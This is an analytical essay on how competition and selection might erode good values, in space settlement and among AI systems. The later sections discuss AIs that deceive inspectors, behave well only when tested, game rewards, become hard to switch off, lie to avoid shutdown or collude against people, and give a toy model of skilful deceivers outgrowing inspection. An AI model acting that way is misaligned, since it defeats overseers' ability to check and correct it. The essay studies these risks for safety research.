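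He lists other ways good values might be a handicap. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective way to win might involve suffering or tyranny, which they would count as a loss in itself. They may have fragile human bodies to protect. They will want to check that their successors still share their values, a step that agents who don't care can skip. People may be easier to persuade to adopt some bad values. Agents that stop to think about whether their plans are right may also lose to those that don't.

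Some of these traits can also help an agent compete. An agent known to keep its word can make deals that a liar can't, and one that stops to think can avoid some traps. Carlsmith is wary of taking too much comfort in the success of liberal societies, because a century or so of history covers few of the ways people or machines might organize themselves.

An audience member objected that most of the handicaps could apply to either side, since a bad agent might also have rules it won't break or treasures it must guard. Carlsmith admitted that his method was "a little cheat-sy", because he could pick from all possible values the ones that would beat ours, and the competitors who actually appear may not have those values. This seems to be the best reason for optimism from the discussion. It is weaker when the population is very large and varied, because it is then more likely that some competitor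 lacks each of the handicaps. He also pointed out that there may be no single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

The written comments disagreed about how much was at stake. One commenter put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80 per cent, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Another thought people should get used to more competition than they find comfortable, and doubted that everything of value would vanish unless we froze human values for ever. A third suggested that the argument uses "values" in two senses: the habits by which something survives, such as an animal's instincts or a traditional culture's rules, and goals that have nothing to do with survival. An agent with goals of the second kind can keep them while copying a rival's strategy, but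 an agent whose values are its way of life would lose them by adopting the rival's way of life.

That distinction explains much of the disagreement. A philanthropist who wants to reduce suffering in the year 3000 can devote herself entirely to competing until then and lose nothing she cares about except time. A monk who values a life of prayer can't do the same, and neither can Bostrom's hobbyists, because they would have to give up the activities they value.

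Another questioner asked why Carlsmith expected competition to wear away goodness when markets usually reward firms for giving people what they want. He answered that markets serve wants in proportion to the money behind them. Two unconscious agents, one collecting staples and the other paperclips, could each get what it wants by trading in a perfectly efficient market.

Someone else in the audience observed that nobody today is a pure locust, so the first ones would be only partly locusts. Carlsmith thought the pressure would be the same at every stage. People begin by wanting growth for the sake of something else, and those who start to want it for itself may do slightly better. For example, a company whose founder wanted to make good shoes can end up with managers who care only about its size, and they may well run it more profitably than he did.

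## Competition for unclaimed resources in space

Saving resources to spend later works only if competition leaves some to spend, and it might not. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagined settlers spreading from star to star through space that nobody owns. He argued that after a very long time, the settlers in front would be those who did whatever kept them there, even if they had to use up most of the resources they found to reach the next place sooner.

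### Hanson's model of the frontier

A "seed" in Hanson's paper is a probe that can found a colony, and an "oasis" is a place, such as a star system, where a colony can grow. After a seed lands, its colony builds up material for some years and then launches seeds of its own, many of which break down or hit dust on the way. The number of surviving seeds that one colony delivers is

G = R / (C × A),

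where R is the material it has available for launching, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive. R grows the longer the colony waits, A grows with distance, and faster or tougher seeds have a higher C. From one landing to the next takes

T = s + δ + x/v

years, where s is the time the colony spends growing, δ is the time a seed needs to stop, x is the distance and v is the seed's speed. Settlers at the leading edge are those whose choices make x/T, their average speed of advance, as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

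Suppose each colony at the front delivered two surviving seeds. A colony that launched slightly earlier would have less material and deliver fewer seeds, but those seeds would land further ahead. As long as it averaged more than one surviving seed, its descendants would multiply and form a new front. This selection for earlier launches stops only when each colony at the front produces one successful new colony on average, however many seeds it launches.

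An example with invented figures shows how this affects resources. A colony starts with one unit of material and doubles it every five years. Half of the seeds still in flight are destroyed every ten light years. Sending a seed at half the speed of light takes 1,000 units of material, and sending one at 90 per cent of the speed of light takes 10,000. Seeds can stop instantly.

| Hop (light years) | Seed speed (share of light speed) | Units needed for one survivor | Years growing | Years in flight | Average advance (share of light speed) |
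|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2,000 | 55 | 20 | 13% |
| 10 | 90% | 20,000 | 71 | 11 | 12% |
| 100 | 50% | 1 million | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 100 | 90% | 10 million | 116 | 111 | 44% |

Fast seeds speed up expansion only over long hops, because over short ones growing the extra material takes longer than the faster flight saves. Over long hops, the settlers who win the race use ten million units to found one colony. Settlers who wanted to keep half their material to live on would have to let it double once more before launching. That would add five years to each hop and slow their advance by about 2 per cent, which is enough for them to lose their place at the frontier.

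Hanson's conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- Settlers differ in their values, or their values mutate, and each colony is free to act on its own.
- Expansion goes on long enough, without meeting a wave from elsewhere, for selection to decide who is in front.
- Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, so whoever lands first keeps the place.
- Technology has stopped changing, and nothing travels faster than light.
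- Differences in the cost of defending a system don't matter.

He didn't claim that these were the only reasonable assumptions, and he ignored differences between oases until late in the paper.

### What the front leaves behind

Most of the settled universe would eventually lie far behind the colonisation front, so what happens there matters more than what happens at the front. Hanson expected that if settlers who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, most would hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilisations.

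The settlers would still leave some resources behind, however. Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass might take too long to help settlers stay in front, in which case they would not do it. He suggested that such a wave might have passed through our region long ago. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1 per cent of each star's light, which would be strange if settled civilisations used everything within reach.

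If so, astronomers should eventually find a distant wall of activity, a shortage of the resources that support rapid growth, and perhaps some waste. Hanson acknowledged a simpler explanation for the quiet sky, that expanding civilisations are extremely rare.

Slower settlers could use the resources that the first wave leaves behind, which weakens the pessimistic reading of Hanson's model. Hanson called this perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. He calculated that a second wave from the same origin would cover less than half the volume of the first if it travelled at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed (0.79 cubed is 0.49). But half of an enormous volume could hold a great many good lives. When a correspondent on the Extropians list suggested that mutation would turn some pioneers into squatters, Hanson found this plausible but said he had not modelled it.

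### Could anyone enforce a claim?

Wei Dai pressed Hanson on property rights soon after Hanson announced the paper on the list in March 1998. Hanson replied that rights that had any effect would slow the expansion and so tempt some settlers to slip ahead. He called them "sooners", after the people who sneaked into Oklahoma before its land rush officially opened. The effort needed to catch them would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai answered that the enforcers would have to be other settlers in the same area.

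That would work only if enough neighbours wanted to enforce the rule. A court on Earth would not learn of a violation 1,000 light years away for 1,000 years, and its police would take even longer to get there. But local settlers could watch one another, much as miners in a remote camp can respect each other's claims without a sheriff.

Dai also suggested that large regions might concentrate on racing at their borders and leave their interiors alone. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to see.

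Current law is a weak basis for governing claims to resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies, but since 2015 American law has let citizens own what they extract from them. A company can therefore keep what it mines from an asteroid, but it can't reserve the asteroid by announcing a claim. This is close to Hanson's rule that whoever gets there first wins. These rules also assume that governments can enforce them on the companies they regulate.

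Hanson did not regard the race as inevitable. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that the mix of personalities on the frontier depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Carlsmith counts the burning of the commons among the races that a treaty could stop. But selection might eventually fill the frontier with settlers who want speed for its own sake and would not sign a treaty, so the best time for an agreement is before the seeds leave.

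### Shulman's reply

The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that good settlers would not need a treaty to get their share. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to expand at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill space with people living rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to spread as fast as possible. (Carlsmith later used the word "Locusts" in much the same way.) Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand the way Locusts do until they reached the most distant galaxies available, and only then start creating happy lives.

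The Eudaimonians would have to carry instructions to create good lives later, but the extra load would be tiny. A self-copying probe already needs engines, factories, an artificial intelligence to run it, and a huge store of technical knowledge. Shulman guessed that these instructions might add a billionth to the probe's data and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts. Meteorites and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference.

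Selection can act on so small a handicap only over a limited distance, because the universe is expanding and galaxies beyond some billions of light years recede too fast for any probe to reach. Without that limit, even this handicap would eventually matter. Shulman also expected probes to mutate much less than living things, since computers can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors.

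His argument is stronger for the Eudaimonians' share of resources than for the total that survives. For much of the race, they would burn resources as the Locusts do whenever this gained them more than they burned. They could stop as the universe filled up, since burning the last systems is pointless when there is nowhere left to go. About half the volume of a sphere lies in the outer fifth of its radius, so if the Eudaimonians burned everything they took in the inner four-fifths and nothing beyond it, they would still have about half of their systems intact.

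### Delays that compound and delays that do not

How much a handicap matters depends on how often the settlers pay it. Suppose that the two sides race towards a galaxy a billion light years away, using the 100-light-year hops in the last row of the table. The Locusts need ten million hops of about 227 years each, so they arrive after 2.27 billion years. (Real hops between galaxies would have to be much longer.)

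| What the careful settlers do | How often they pay | How late they arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Keep half the material at every stop | 5 years at every hop | 50 million years |
| Debate what they want before launching | 1,000 years, once | 1,000 years |
| Carry instructions for later | A trillionth of the travel time | About 20 hours |

At the same average speed, the Locusts can cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide in about 227,000 years, so a lead of 50 million years lets them take every star in it. With a lead of 1,000 years, they have spread only about 440 light years from their landing point, and the careful settlers can begin elsewhere in the same galaxy. A long debate at home therefore seems to put little at risk if it lasts thousands of years and not millions. But if the Locusts could land at every star in the galaxy at once, even a 1,000-year delay might be far too long.

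So Shulman is right about settlers who postpone their spending. Settlers who insist on inspecting each new colony before it launches are worse off, because even a short inspection causes a long delay when it is repeated ten million times.

But the number of hops might be much smaller than Hanson supposed. In *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg considered a civilisation that sends probes from one solar system directly to every galaxy it can reach. A five-year pause at each stop would then delay arrival at a distant galaxy by five years instead of 50 million. *Space races* similarly points out that short hops give evolutionary pressures many generations to act on, while long-range settlement gives them few. Hanson's selection effect therefore depends heavily on how far a probe can fly before it has to stop and build another.

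### After the race ends

Shulman's plan, like any plan to save now and spend later, works only if the settlers can hold what they have, perhaps for billions of years, after they stop racing. Hanson left this out when he ignored differences in the resources needed for defence.

Suppose a system holds 100 units of resources, its owners use some for defence, and an attacker wants the rest. If the attacker needs ten units to overcome each unit of defence, the owners can use about 9 for defence and keep 91, because an attack would use up as much as it gained. If overcoming a unit of defence takes one unit of attack, they have to use 50. If one unit of attack overcomes ten of defence, they must use about 91 and keep 9. In the rest of the debate, "defensive advantage" refers to the first case. In the last case, the patient settlers hold their territory but can use little of it for anything except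 defence.

### Does space favour the defender?

In an online essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Each galaxy is fully settled by a civilisation with technology at the limit of known physics. Millidge is not a physicist and warns that he could easily be wrong about details. He considers three kinds of weapon.

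**Lasers** give no warning because nothing can outrun their light. Millidge thinks a galaxy could focus about 10³⁵ watts on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. Breaking up the Earth takes about 10³² joules, so on his figures the beam would need a thousandth of a second. (He gives ten microseconds, which looks like a mistake.) But the attackers would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could predict where a star would be by then, but not where to find a habitat that changed course at random.

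**High-speed projectiles** can steer towards such a habitat as they approach. Because they travel slower than light, the defenders may see them coming. For a projectile launched from distance D at speed v, the longest possible warning is D/v − D/c, its travel time minus that of the light from its launch. For one launched from Andromeda at 90 per cent of light speed, this is about 278,000 years.

The defenders only need to knock a projectile off course. Accelerating one kilogram to that speed takes about 10¹⁷ joules, while about two million joules of laser light, striking it from the side a year before impact, would make it miss by 100 kilometres. Even if only a millionth of the light hit the target, the attacker would use about 50,000 times as much energy as the defender. The real advantage would be smaller because projectiles can hide or steer back on course, but the ratio is large enough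 to leave plenty of room for error.

**Invasion ships** have to slow down when they arrive, which points their exhaust at the defenders and could give away a surprise attack. They must also carry fuel for braking, and the invaders then have to fight an enemy whose factories are close by while their own are millions of light years away.

Millidge concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage and that an attacker would lose more than it could gain in a war between equals. He makes exceptions for attackers driven by hatred and for defenders who are young or careless. A civilisation that gathers around its stars is easy to hit, so a cautious one would scatter its people among billions of moving habitats.

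An anonymous critique, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, concludes that he is probably right but disputes several of his steps. One objection is that gunners spread across a galaxy can't coordinate their lasers during a battle, because signals between them travel no faster than light. They could agree on a firing plan long in advance, but they couldn't change targets together from one second to the next, which helps the defender.

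A more serious difficulty is that Hanson's settlers would have rivals at neighbouring stars rather than in another galaxy. A projectile launched from five light years away at 90 per cent of light speed gives at most about 200 days' warning, and one at 99 per cent gives 18 days. A laser aimed from there relies on information only five years old. Defence may still take fewer resources than attack at that range, but Millidge's argument relies heavily on the much greater distance between galaxies.

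Gwern's *Colder War* lists four conditions that made a first strike tempting in the early Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, each was devastating, nobody could block them, and nobody could see them in time to respond. A laser attack on a planet would meet all four, but an attack on scattered, moving habitats would not, since many would survive to hit back.

Military opinion about present-day space is divided too. Townsend (2020) argues in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that strategists wrongly believe attack has the advantage in orbit, and that this belief is driving an arms race. Satellites are a poor guide to how star systems would be attacked or defended, but settlers could make a similar mistake. If they wrongly think they can't defend themselves, they may strike first, or keep racing when they could safely stop.

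In *War in space*, Rob Wiblin, who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that if Millidge is right, whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so a land grab lasting a few million years could decide who owns what for billions of years. Even a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by staying at home than by invading its neighbours. Humanity doesn't have this protection yet, because it lives on one planet whose position an enemy could predict far in advance. Wiblin thinks an attack in the next thousand years is very unlikely, because none has come in the last billion years.

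### A fifth of the future

The commenter under Carlsmith's talk who put the loss from unrestrained locusts at about 20 per cent was relying on the same idea. The commenter argued that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever gets to some resources first can use a small fraction of them on defence and be fairly safe unless an attacker uses far more. The commenter gave this 80 per cent odds, which implies an expected loss of 20 per cent only if locusts take nothing when defence has the advantage and everything when it does not.

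The estimate seems too low, because a defensive advantage protects only systems that someone already holds. Locusts could still take unclaimed systems by getting there first. If they settled a tenth of the universe, the expected loss would be 28 per cent (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1), and if they settled half, it would be 60 per cent. The expected loss would stay near 20 per cent only if locusts were slow, or rare when the land grab began.

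The commenter also argued that the most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy may be too large to dodge attacks. Safety would then require people to live in less efficient ones, which could waste far more resources than the weapons use. Millidge accepts that scattering reduces efficiency but doesn't estimate by how much.

Another danger is vacuum decay. Physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it isn't, a disturbance could tip it into another state, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. The commenter thought there was about a 40 per cent chance that someone could cause this deliberately, but left it out of the definition of defensive advantage because it would win nobody any resources. That is reasonable as a definition, but no local defence would protect against vacuum decay. A comment on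 another copy of Carlsmith's talk pointed out that somebody with very few resources might be able to destroy everything unless there was policing everywhere, and that a race to launch probes would make such policing harder to set up in time.

An audience member asked Carlsmith what would happen if a civilisation restrained its own competition and then met aliens who had not. He answered that it would lose to fully grown power-seekers or get caught in wasteful arms races, though he guessed that no aliens are close enough to meet. If Millidge is right, Carlsmith conceded too much, because a restrained civilisation could probably hold its own galaxy as long as it had settled the galaxy before the aliens arrived and had not neglected its defences.

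## Selection among artificial intelligence systems

Companies already copy, alter and scrap AI systems in large numbers. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If he is right about both, the most influential AIs will care little for people. He argues that even if some developers build kind AIs, others will build less kind ones that outcompete them.

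### How AI systems meet the conditions for selection

Hendrycks expects many different AIs instead of a single dominant one, since an army, a company and a person who wants help with email need different things. Selection doesn't require exact copying, because later systems will resemble earlier ones whenever a developer adjusts an existing model, reuses its training data or imitates a rival's product. People will prefer some systems to others, and the preferred ones will spread faster.

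He supports this with the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next and contains nothing specific to biology. Let z be a system's score on the trait, w the number of copies it leaves, and Δz the difference between a copy's score and its original's. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of copies. The first term is selection, and it is positive when high-scoring systems leave more copies. The second term covers everything that changes between original and copy, including errors and deliberate improvements.

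In a hypothetical population of chatbots, half flatter their users in 20 per cent of answers and leave one successor each, while the other half flatter in 40 per cent and leave three. Selection alone raises the average rate of flattery from 30 to 35 per cent. If developers also retrain every successor to flatter 8 percentage points less than its predecessor, the average falls to 27 per cent.

Hendrycks writes that once the basic conditions hold, selection is certain and only its intensity is in question. But in the flattery example, the chatbots improve despite quite intense selection, because the developers' deliberate changes outweigh it.

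He expects strong pressure partly because AI generations could be very short, with programs altering their own code thousands of times an hour. This may exaggerate the speed of selection, which requires comparing the altered programs as well as producing them. It could take months to find out which of two AI managers runs a company better.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls an organism or an AI selfish when it makes its own information more likely to spread, often at the expense of others, whatever its motives. The lancet liver fluke, one of his examples, bears no malice towards the ant it infects, but it makes the ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats them both. Hendrycks adds that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless is often selfish in this sense. He also counts AIs that help each other but not people as selfish, because they help spread information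 like their own.

The definition is consistent but covers very different things. An obedient program that puts translators out of work is selfish by this standard, and so is a program that lies to stop its owner switching it off. The loss of control that Hendrycks describes depends mainly on programs like the second, so the replacement of workers by AIs is only weak evidence that it will happen.

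### Firms and armies as the selectors

Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AIs broad tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign, with limits such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it. That AI may seldom break the law, but it outperforms its rivals whenever doing so is profitable. Supervision costs money, so an owner stops checking an AI that has gone months without needing correction.

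Armies face a similar choice. In one of his examples, commanders think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their weapons if they give them more autonomy, but will certainly lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They may well accept the risk. If both sides do, and the risks are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one side loses control, and neither has gained an advantage.

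Hendrycks thinks that under such pressures, an AI would spread faster if it was useful, seemed useful, was hard to switch off, or acquired resources and influence. For example, an AI that runs everything in an office, from payroll to door locks, may survive a budget cut that eliminates a better AI the office depends on less.

To show that competition already erodes safety, he contrasts later systems with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by following rules that engineers could read. The later systems learned from millions of games or from text on the internet. They were far more capable, but their makers understood them less well and did not foresee some of their abilities. This is good evidence that developers will trade transparency for performance, but not that the newer systems seek power. Another of his examples supports the optimists. People abandoned Internet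 Explorer because it was slow, unstable and insecure, and moved to browsers that served them better.

Hendrycks expects selection to change AIs' goals too. If AIs could rewrite their own values, the AIs that came to value their own spread above everything else would win, a process he calls "fitness convergence". The winners would closely resemble Carlsmith's locusts. Hendrycks thinks an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly against rivals without that obsession. But if Christiano's strategy-stealing argument is right, a patient paperclip maker could behave exactly like a locust until the competition was over. Hendrycks's prediction therefore depends on other goals being a handicap, and he doesn't estimate how large a handicap they would be.

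### Do people breed AIs for service?

The economist Tyler Cowen thought such an alarming conclusion called for a formal model. His post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, names two things the model should include. First, people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and few people want a ruthless assistant. Second, owners can pay AIs by results. If an AI doesn't mind risk, its owner can charge it a fixed fee for a job and let it keep whatever it earns, which gives it every reason to work well. If it dislikes risk, it will slack somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If it does nothing, people will stop investing in AIs like it.

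The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made a similar point by comparing AI development to domestication. Boudry (2025) explains in *The Selfish Machine* that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as well as wolves do, but most dogs are friendly because breeders do not breed dogs that attack people. He argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, a test that house cats only partly pass. In early 2025 he thought AI systems clearly passed it, since companies decided which ones to develop and release, and were trying hard to make them harmless.

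Boudry adds that fierce competition between breeders need not produce fierce animals. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on safety. Rival governments may want killer robots, but not robots that turn on their makers.

Airlines are a favourable example because a crash is public and kills customers. A company whose AI talks strangers into buying things has less reason to demand honesty from the AI, because the company keeps the profit while the strangers bear the harm.

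One reply to both objections, suggested by Hendrycks's paper, is that people can only choose AIs that *seem* to serve them. For example, developers who try to reward an AI for telling the truth actually reward it for saying what they believe is true. Hendrycks also notes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people learned to behave while others were watching.

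A crude model of the kind Cowen wanted shows what this reply requires. Suppose that, of every 1,000 AIs at the start, 989 are honest, ten are clumsy deceivers and one is a skilful deceiver. Deceivers seem more useful than they are, so customers copy them 10 per cent more often than honest AIs. In each round, inspectors catch and scrap 20 per cent of the clumsy deceivers but only 2 per cent of the skilful ones. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of clumsy deceivers to honest AIs by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, and the ratio of skilful deceivers to honest AIs by 1.1 × 0.98 = 1.078.

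| Rounds | Clumsy deceivers per 989 honest AIs | Skilful deceivers per 989 honest AIs | Deceivers' share of all AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 43 | 4% |
| 100 | almost none | 1,800 | 65% |
| 150 | almost none | 78,000 | 99% |

After ten rounds the proportion of deceivers has halved, but by removing the deceivers they can detect, the inspectors have left more room for those they can't. If they caught just over 9 per cent of the skilful deceivers in each round, those would decline too. Hendrycks's argument therefore requires both that deception gives an advantage and that inspection stays below this fairly modest standard, round after round.

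That could happen if AIs become cleverer than their inspectors. Dog breeding is different in this respect, because no dog can work out what its breeder is testing for. The outcome is less likely if inspectors can use AIs of their own or look inside the systems they test.

Boudry accepts that AIs could evolve a lust for dominance if people let them compete without human control. Hendrycks thinks competition will push people to give up that control, particularly once AIs do much of the work of designing their successors. They disagree mainly about how long people will keep deciding which AIs get copied.

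### Why biology's routes to altruism may fail

Selection often favours animals that help others, but Hendrycks doubts that it would make AIs help people. An animal may help another to have the favour returned or to earn a good reputation. People could return favours to AIs as long as the AIs needed something from them. Hendrycks thinks that once AIs were far more capable than people, they would have as little reason to cooperate with us as we have to cooperate with ravens. Some trade might still be worthwhile because of comparative advantage, but perhaps not enough to keep people safe.

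Animals also help their relatives. A gene for helping can spread when rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper. r is close to zero between a person and an AI, so the condition fails even when the cost is small. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) r is 1 between exact copies of an AI, so AIs might be extremely generous to their own copies.

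Groups whose members cooperate can also beat groups of cheats. But a group of AIs that includes slower human members may lose to one without them, and cooperative groups can be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

Finally, very intelligent AIs might discover through reasoning that they ought to treat people well. Hendrycks replies that this would happen only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, they are good for people, and AIs choose to follow them. An AI that concluded it should maximize total pleasure might decide to replace people with digital minds that could experience more pleasure.

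These arguments are fairly convincing for AIs whose spread no longer depends on people. But while people control the copying, selection can favour AIs that help them, even without kinship or the expectation of a favour in return. Wheat isn't related to people and can't exchange favours with them, but it spread across the world because people grew it for food.

### The countermeasures Hendrycks considers

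Developers can try to reward the right behaviour, but AIs often find loopholes. In one boat-racing game, an AI that scored points for hitting targets circled repeatedly to hit the same three. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but still scored more points than AIs that finished the course. Even if an AI pursues its goal correctly, the goal may leave out something important. Hendrycks therefore suggests a "moral parliament", a simulated debate in which each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If utilitarians had 40 per cent of the delegates and two other schools had 30 per cent each, no single theory could outvote the rest.

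Testing can also fail, because an AI might behave well only when it detects a test. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that did something similar, reducing their emissions during official tests. Hendrycks hopes that researchers will learn to interpret an AI's internal workings. They could also build in an artificial "conscience", a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions. Honesty alone would not be enough, because an AI might sincerely believe that a dangerous plan was safe. Selection may even favour such self-deception, as it perhaps has in people. He cites a survey in which 94 per cent of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field.

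Hendrycks also proposes an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of AIs that would protect people and one another from any AI that tried to seize power. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and its members might unite against people. The second danger is particularly serious for him because he has already argued that selection would lead AIs to cooperate with each other and leave humans out.

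He concludes by recommending more safety research and close cooperation between companies and between countries. He also thinks that nobody should give AIs rights for several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to decide which AIs survive, and that developers should avoid building AIs that can suffer.

### Experiments on side effects

Selective breeding often produces traits that breeders didn't intend. Pugs bred for flat faces, for example, struggle to breathe. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most chatbots.

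Each population had 20 agents. All ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) and received 100 units of currency for submitting any answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged them one unit for each token (a short word or part of one) they wrote.

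Agents started with 1,000 units. Whenever one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt they rewrote from that of a top-five earner. In a third, neutral condition, they made no payments and replaced two agents at random each round. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
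|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also did less working, not because mistakes were rewarded. In the market with fines, selection probably caused only part of the improvement, since accuracy also rose in the neutral condition. That rise may have been chance, but the rewriting itself may have tended to produce more careful agents. (This would be the second term in the Price equation.) The token charge reduced accuracy to 10 per cent despite any such tendency.

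Selection pressure was severe in both markets, where an average first-round agent lost more than 200 units a round, enough to bankrupt it by the fifth round. In the last round, agents that paid for tokens still lost about 60 units each, so their populations had not finished adapting.

The researchers set the payments and chose two traits that they expected to be linked, so the collapse in accuracy was not very surprising. Real customers would also stop paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. The result matters more for qualities that customers can't check, which could decline in the same way without anyone noticing. None of the agents became selfish in any alarming sense. Pilgrim and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment, by Ying and others, in which agents bidding for contracts began to misrepresent their abilities, but those agents were rewriting their own instructions,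 and there was no selection among them.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AIs to win over an audience would make them less truthful. They used two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played 20 audience members, who commented on pairs of messages and chose the ones they preferred. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama to produce the kind of message the audience preferred and, in one version of the method, to also predict the comments. The table gives the results for that version.

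| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Messages with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across both training methods, harmful content increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to be truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate. When human judges compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's 56 per cent of the time, so its advantage was not limited to simulated customers.

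The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. In the run where sales rose by 6.3 per cent, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent. Most of the increases were also small in absolute terms, and some of the false claims were minor. One post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news report said at least 78.

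The researchers trained the models to win audience approval, and the extra falsehoods were a by-product. But the simulated customers never received the product, so they couldn't return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. Each model also went through only one course of training, with no population of rivals reproducing over many generations.

### Experiments on cooperation and arms races

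Selection can also have welcome side effects. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) gave each of 12 agents ten units of a resource and let them donate to one another, with the recipient getting twice what the donor gave. Everyone gains if everyone is generous, but each agent does better in the short term by giving nothing. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before devising their own. The process ran for ten generations.

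Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and became much richer than those running Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those running GPT-4o. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude agents became richer still. The researchers selected for wealth, so the cooperation was a by-product. All three models are now old, and results varied between runs of the same model. The agents knew that the richest half would survive. Without a neutral condition, the experiment could not separate the effect of selection from any tendency of new agents to change their strategies anyway.

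This is mild evidence that competition doesn't always make AIs ruthless. It doesn't contradict Hendrycks, who expects AIs to cooperate with each other. Vallinder and Hughes point out that people would not want AI agents to collude against them.

A third kind of experiment sets up an arms race directly. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the researchers evolved a new program to beat all the previous winners. A program's score depended on how long it survived and how few rivals survived with it.

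On average, a program evolved against a single opponent beat or tied with only 28 per cent of human-written programs. Over many rounds, the winners became better at beating human-written programs they had never met, so they were doing more than keeping pace with each other. Winners from 96 separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not become more similar. The researchers chose the scoring rule but had not expected this convergence.

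Independent races converged only weakly, and only in averages over many runs, so they offer limited help in predicting which traits would win in the long run. On the logarithmic curve that Kumar and colleagues fitted, going from ten rounds to 100 would bring only about as much convergence as going from one to ten. The experiment also left old winners unchanged, whereas defeated rivals in a real arms race would adapt, and it evolved only the programs, not the AI that wrote them.

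Tierra, an older simulation in which self-copying programs competed for processor time, is a purer example of an unplanned result. The programs shrank, and parasites appeared among them.

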